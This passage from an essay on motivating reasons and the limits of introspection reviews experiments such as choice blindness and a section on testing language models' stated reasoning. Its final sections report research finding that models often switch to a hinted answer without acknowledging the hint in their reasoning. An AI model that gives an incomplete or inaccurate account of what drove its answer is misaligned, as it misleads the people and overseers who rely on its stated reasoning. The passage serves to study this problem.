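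We may still ask why the volunteer's will adopts one goal and not the other. If it does so because she cares more about people in need, her desires seem to explain her choice after all. If nothing explains it, the choice looks arbitrary, as it did when Nozick suggested that people give their reasons weight in deciding. Vogelmann allows that desires, in the broad sense, can cause a person to decide as she does. But he thinks these desires are just dispositions to decide in light of certain considerations, so they can't explain deciding away.

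He also denies that a second-order desire could do what Sinhababu needs it to. An addict may want more than anything not to be moved by her desire for a drug, but this doesn't stop the desire from moving her. Nor does a dieter's wish to ignore dessert make dessert less tempting. Sinhababu could reply that in these cases the second-order desire is too weak at the moment of choice, however much the person cares about it in general, which his first condition allows for.

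But the addict's task also differs from Mara's. The addict only needs to avoid taking the drug, so it is enough if something outweighs her desire for it. Mara wants to accept the invitation without being moved at all by her desire for the fee. Outweighing that desire would not help her, because it also favors accepting and could still contribute to her doing so.

People may have ways to choose which reason they act on. *How Is Willpower Possible?* defines willpower as a set of mental processes that can weaken, suppress or block a person's active desires, and explains this ability by dividing the mind into parts. In *Deliberative Agency, Self-Control, and the Divided Mind*, Altehenger combines a divided-mind account with the hydraulic model to answer Jay Wallace's charge that the model leaves no room for genuine deliberation. If people can suppress a desire that tempts them away from what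 they mean to do, they can perhaps also suppress one that favours it, but that would need separate evidence.

The benevolent volunteer is a harder case for Sinhababu. She may never have thought about her motives, and so have no desire about which one moves her. On his account, nothing then blocks her desire to get into university. He could say that this desire produces no force because her attention is on the people she wants to help. This is plausible if she hardly thinks about university, but less so if she is thinking about both benefits when she decides. In that case, he would have to say that she volunteers for both reasons, whatever she believes.

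Jane's case is harder for Vogelmann to explain. She recognises the King's kindness as an incentive, so it is not obvious why her will can't adopt a plan to marry him for that alone. Another of Vogelmann's examples suggests that it might. He imagines a second volunteer who cares about other people and about university as much as the first, but who loves volleyball more. Without the prospect of university, the first would still volunteer, but the second would go to volleyball practice instead. Vogelmann thinks it would be odd to conclude that only the first volunteers purely for the sake of others, when the two differ only in how much they like volleyball. Similarly, someone who valued kindness and money as Jane does, but minded grey hair less, would have married the King even if he were poor. Searle could argue that how much Jane minds grey hair should not determine whether she can marry for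 kindness.

But this difference matters. The King's kindness isn't enough to overcome Jane's reluctance, so if she marries him, his money must have helped. Similarly, the second volunteer would be playing volleyball if there were no university to get into, so the wish to get in seems to have helped bring about the decision to volunteer.

If an intention is a plan, Jane's failure has a better explanation. A plan affects what a person does when circumstances change. Suppose the King lost his fortune before the wedding. If Jane had planned to marry him only for his kindness, the loss would give her no reason to call the wedding off. But she knows she would call it off, so she can't sincerely settle on that plan, just as most people can't settle on drinking a toxin they expect to leave in the glass. Defenders of the will can therefore agree with Sinhababu about Jane, as long as they accept that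 the strength of a person's desires limits which goals she can adopt.

Sinhababu and Vogelmann still disagree about people for whom either reason would be enough. Sinhababu thinks that Mara accepts for both the meeting and the fee unless she has a desire about which should move her, while Vogelmann thinks she can simply settle on one. This is hard to test by asking what she would do in other circumstances, because the meeting and the fee each outweigh the journey. She would travel if the organisers withdrew the fee, and she would also travel if her colleague were away.

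## How far can a stated "because" be trusted?

If "because" makes a claim about what moved Mara, she can sincerely say that she accepted for the meeting rather than the fee and still be wrong. Asking for her reasons may also change what she decides, if a friend asks while she is still making up her mind.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it had influenced them, nearly everyone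 denied it.

People also made the opposite mistake and named influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. For some students, they left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Nisbett and Wilson then showed the description to the students who had not read it, and these students predicted almost exactly the effect that the others had reported.

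Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on a general theory about what makes a story moving. On this view, people explain their own choices much as an observer would, by picking a plausible cause. Their explanations are correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If so, Mara is probably right that she accepted in order to meet her colleague, but a friend who knew about the invitation could have given the same explanation.

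These experiments don't show how often people are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected mistakes, though they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Early critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes they claimed people can't report. A reanalysis of a related experiment found evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

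*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection to the stocking experiment. It argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. Someone could be aware of the process without being aware of its causes. Suppose a shopper chose the last pair because it felt softer. Its position may explain why it felt softer, but she never weighed its position, just as Mara never weighed the good mood she was in when the invitation arrived. "It felt softer" could then correctly state her motivating reason, even though it leaves out part of the explanation.

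This defence works only if the pair felt softer to her before she chose it. If she first settled on the last pair and then looked for something good about it, softness was not her reason. The experiment can't show which of these happened. It also can't show that position influenced any particular shopper, since some who chose the last pair would have chosen it wherever it was.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

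Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a test of individual explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. It was usually the one they had chosen, but in three of these cases he used a card trick to hand over the other one.

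Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, when they happened. The figure is no more than 26 per cent even with those they mentioned afterwards included. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some five and some as long as they liked. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but it made no difference whether the two faces were similar.

Most participants explained why they had chosen a face they had actually turned down. Some gave reasons that couldn't have applied to their original choice. For example, one man who had picked a blonde woman said he liked the dark hair of the woman in the photograph he was holding. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found no difference in confidence, detail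 or emotion between explanations of real and swapped choices.

Johansson and colleagues called this "choice blindness". It shows more clearly than the stocking experiment that a person can sincerely give a reason that played no part in her choice, assuming she really hasn't noticed the swap. It also shows that we can't recognise such reasons by how confident or detailed they sound. But it doesn't follow that people are usually wrong about why they made choices nobody has tampered with.

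In *Choice awareness and manipulation blindness*, Mouratidou objects to the name "choice blindness" and prefers "manipulation blindness", because the participants failed to notice the swap. They could have been fully aware of their choice when they made it and forgotten a few seconds later which face they had chosen.

### Guided interviews

If people mainly forget, helping them remember should make a difference. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with 30 students. After one of the three swapped choices, the interviewer left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the choice. She asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how the student knew the choice was made. She never asked "why", because the team thought this question leads people to justify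 a choice instead of describing it.

After these interviews, students detected 80 per cent of the swaps, compared with 33 per cent without an interview. Both figures include swaps that they identified only after learning about the trick. On turning over the photograph, students noticed 32 per cent of the swaps with an interview and 10 per cent without.

The difference is large, but it comes from only about 25 interviews, and the interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped. The team checked the transcripts for hints about the faces and found none, though a transcript wouldn't show an encouraging look. The interviewed students also had a long time to memorize the original face before they saw the wrong one, whereas the others saw the wrong face at once.

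A student can detect a swap just by remembering the face she chose, and she could still be wrong about what attracted her to it. The interviews therefore show that people remember a quick choice better than Johansson and colleagues' results suggest, but they provide less evidence that the reasons people give after an interview are the ones that moved them.

The interviews also suggest a problem with the question "Why did you choose her?" In nine of the 18 choices that Petitmengin and colleagues could classify this way, the student had picked the face she preferred, and in the other nine she had ruled out the alternative. Someone who picked a face only because she disliked the other may have no particular reason in its favour. If an experimenter then asks what she liked about it, she may invent one.

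### Noticing without saying so

Participants may also notice a swap without saying so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this on a computer, with colour photographs in place of faces. Each of 41 people chose one photograph from each of 30 pairs, and the program showed them the wrong photograph eight times. They reported 56 per cent of these swaps straight away. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which photographs had been wrong, participants identified more than four-fifths of the swaps they hadn't reported. They rarely picked a photograph that hadn't been swapped, so they weren't just guessing.

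Ten of the 41 had said nothing during the experiment but later identified, on average, almost seven of the eight swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. Participants' pupils also widened more after a swap than after an ordinary choice, even when they didn't report the swap. This suggests the swap had registered in some way, though a pupil can widen without the person being aware of the cause.

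The evidence was weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people reported 60 per cent of the swaps at the time but later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported, with more false alarms. So some people probably miss swapped faces, as Johansson and colleagues thought, though fewer than the original figures imply.

Participants were also more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable, according to *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. A person who trusts the experimenter may doubt her own memory or think it impolite to object.

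These findings partly restore trust in people's awareness of their choices, but not in the reasons they state. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for photographs they hadn't chosen. If they knew the photographs were wrong, they were making up reasons to satisfy the experimenter rather than being mistaken about them. People may do the same when an employer asks why they applied for a job, or a host asks why they came.

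### Snap preferences and considered decisions

Most of these experiments involve choices that take a few seconds and have no consequences. Participants in Johansson and colleagues' experiments usually explained their choices in a sentence or less. A person who finds one face more attractive than another may not have weighed any considerations, so when someone asks for her reasons, she has to come up with them on the spot.

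Mara's decision was different because she thought about her colleague and the journey before she accepted. If she had followed Franklin's advice, she would also have a written list. She would notice if the organisers thanked her for declining. When she gives the meeting as her reason, she can remember thinking about it and doesn't need to guess what might attract someone to a city.

Choice blindness extends beyond faces. In one experiment with jams and teas, people noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. The same team has also reported that people defended moral and political opinions opposite to those they had just given. An opinion on a questionnaire may come from long reflection or be a quick response to an unfamiliar question, so we can't infer much from these reports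 about decisions like Mara's.

Even if Mara deliberated carefully and remembers how important the meeting, the fee and the journey each seemed, she may not know which one moved her. Someone who thinks at length about two good reasons can still act on the less flattering one, as Davidson's poisoner might. Deliberation makes a person much less likely to name a consideration that never occurred to her, but it does less to prevent her from naming the wrong one among those she considered.

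Repeated decisions would allow a better test. Suppose Mara says that the meeting matters twice as much to her as the fee. Researchers could offer her many invitations with different fees and different chances of meeting people she wants to see, then estimate from her choices how much each consideration matters to her. If the meeting counted about twice as much as the fee, her statement would be roughly right. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* addresses choices like these, where each option has several features, and notes that different parts of psychology have given very different answers about how well people understand their own choices.

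Such a test would check what Mara says about how important her reasons are in general, but it would not show which of them she acted on when she accepted this invitation.

### When giving reasons changes the decision

In the studies so far, people explained choices they had already made. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, asked for reasons beforehand. Students looked at five posters and chose one to take home. The posters were Monet's water lilies, Van Gogh's irises, a cartoon of animals in a balloon and two photographs of cats with funny captions, according to Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013). Before choosing, half the students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject, so they also spent time giving reasons, but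 not about the posters.

Students who had not analysed their reasons rated the paintings at about 7 out of 9 and the humorous posters at about 4, and 95 per cent of them took home a painting. Those who had analysed their reasons were more likely to choose a humorous poster. Three weeks later, they were less satisfied with their choice than the others.

Wilson and colleagues think that people who analyse their reasons concentrate on features that are easy to put into words and sound like plausible reasons. It is easier to say that a caption is funny than to say what is pleasing about Monet's water lilies. A person choosing a poster then gives too much weight to the features she can describe, relative to the ones she can't. Three weeks later the effect of the analysis has worn off, and she doesn't much like the poster she chose.

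Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had similarly found that, among 49 students, those who analysed why they felt as they did about strawberry jams agreed less with experts' ratings than those who didn't. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Students who analysed their reasons and students who rated every feature of every course both made choices that matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

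Disagreeing with experts isn't always a mistake, since a student may like a sweeter jam. The poster study is more convincing because it measured the students' own satisfaction. But these are a few studies from one research group, mostly about matters of taste, and the jam study was small. Shafir's custody problem looked just as clear until other researchers repeated his experiments thirty years later, so it would be unwise to conclude that giving reasons generally makes decisions worse.

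If the explanation is right, Franklin's method of writing down pros and cons should work well when the important considerations are easy to state, such as a salary or the length of a journey, and less well when they are hard to state, as in choosing a picture or a companion for a long trip. Priestley's decision about Lord Shelburne probably involved both kinds of consideration, and Franklin's three or four days would have given him time to notice a feeling that he couldn't at first put into words.

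The effect also makes it harder to call a stated reason mistaken, because stating a reason can help to make it the real one. Suppose a student would have taken the Monet, but she writes that the cat poster is funny, is persuaded by what she has written and takes the cat poster. If she then says she took it "because it's funny", that is true. A stated reason can therefore explain a decision accurately but be a poor guide to what the person would have wanted if no one had asked for a reason. A reason that someone invents after a choice can't have led to that choice, although it may well influence the next one.

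### Testing the stated reasons of language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without a particular consideration, which is rarely possible with a person. Many recent models also produce a passage of reasoning before the answer, so there is a stated reason to compare with the effect of the change. The test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
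2. Ask the same question again with one consideration added to the prompt.
3. If the answer has changed accordingly, check whether the stated reasoning mentions the added consideration.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was correct, or what looked like the marking scheme. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

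This design avoids one weakness of the stocking experiment because it compares two answers from the same model to the same question. Models sometimes give different answers to identical prompts, so the design can't prove that the hint changed any particular answer, but the researchers corrected their figures for switches expected by chance. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may acknowledge hints more or less often.

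Omitting a hint can be a different kind of failure depending on the hint. The professor's opinion is evidence about the right answer, so a model that relies on it without saying so leaves out something a person would count as a reason. Some of the other hints were more like the position of the stockings, such as a mark beside the correct answer to every example in the prompt. A pattern like this can affect an answer even if no step in the reasoning treats it as a reason for that answer.

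The model's stated reasoning also differs from most human explanations because it comes before the answer. Like the students' notes about the posters, it can affect the choice. The model generates each new word based on the text so far, so a weak argument early in the reasoning may lead to an answer it would not otherwise have given. Reasoning that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete but still influence the answer. To find out how much it contributes, researchers would have to change the reasoning as well as the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

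### Reasons that leave the answer unchanged

The test works best for considerations that change the answer, and an outweighed con-reason usually doesn't. Suppose a model is deciding for Mara whether to accept the invitation, and researchers add the news of the storm to the prompt. If the net force without the storm is 7, the news will change only about six answers in 1,000, as it would for Mara herself.

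If the researchers check the reasoning only when the answer changes, they will almost never check whether it mentions the storm. The model could leave the storm out of its reasoning every time and still pass nearly all the tests. But if they run each version once, see the same answer and conclude that the storm had no influence, they make the mistake that Payton found in the argument that only pro-reasons explain what people do.

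More runs help, but the number needed depends on how close the choice is. The figures below are rough estimates of how many runs of each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the storm's effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Net force without the storm | P(accept) without the storm | P(accept) with the storm | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 40 |
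| +7 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 1,800 |

The storm is equally strong in both rows, so researchers could save a lot of work by making the choice closer before adding the storm, for example by making the meeting less attractive.

Even a clear result would apply only to the runs as a group. In the first row, the model declines in about 27 of every 100 runs with the storm and would have declined in about 5 without it. The storm therefore accounts for about 22 of the 27 refusals, but the answers don't show which 22. The storm may also have influenced the model in the 73 runs where it accepted. If the reasoning in one of these runs describes the trip as worthwhile "despite the storm", the phrase may accurately report a con-reason that the model took into account, or it may just be a phrase that people often use when they accept invitations in bad weather.

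Researchers can sometimes detect a shift too small to change the answer by looking at the model's scores for each possible answer, as Bianco and Shiller did with Gemma. This is harder when the model reasons first, because its scores then depend on the reasoning it has just produced, and the storm may already have affected that reasoning. The researchers would still need to compare many passages of reasoning with the storm and many without it.

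People's decision times may reveal what their choices don't, but only over many similar decisions. Suppose Mara says that she accepted an invitation in spite of the journey. If she has only ever had one such invitation, neither her choice nor the time she took can show whether the journey really made her less inclined to accept.
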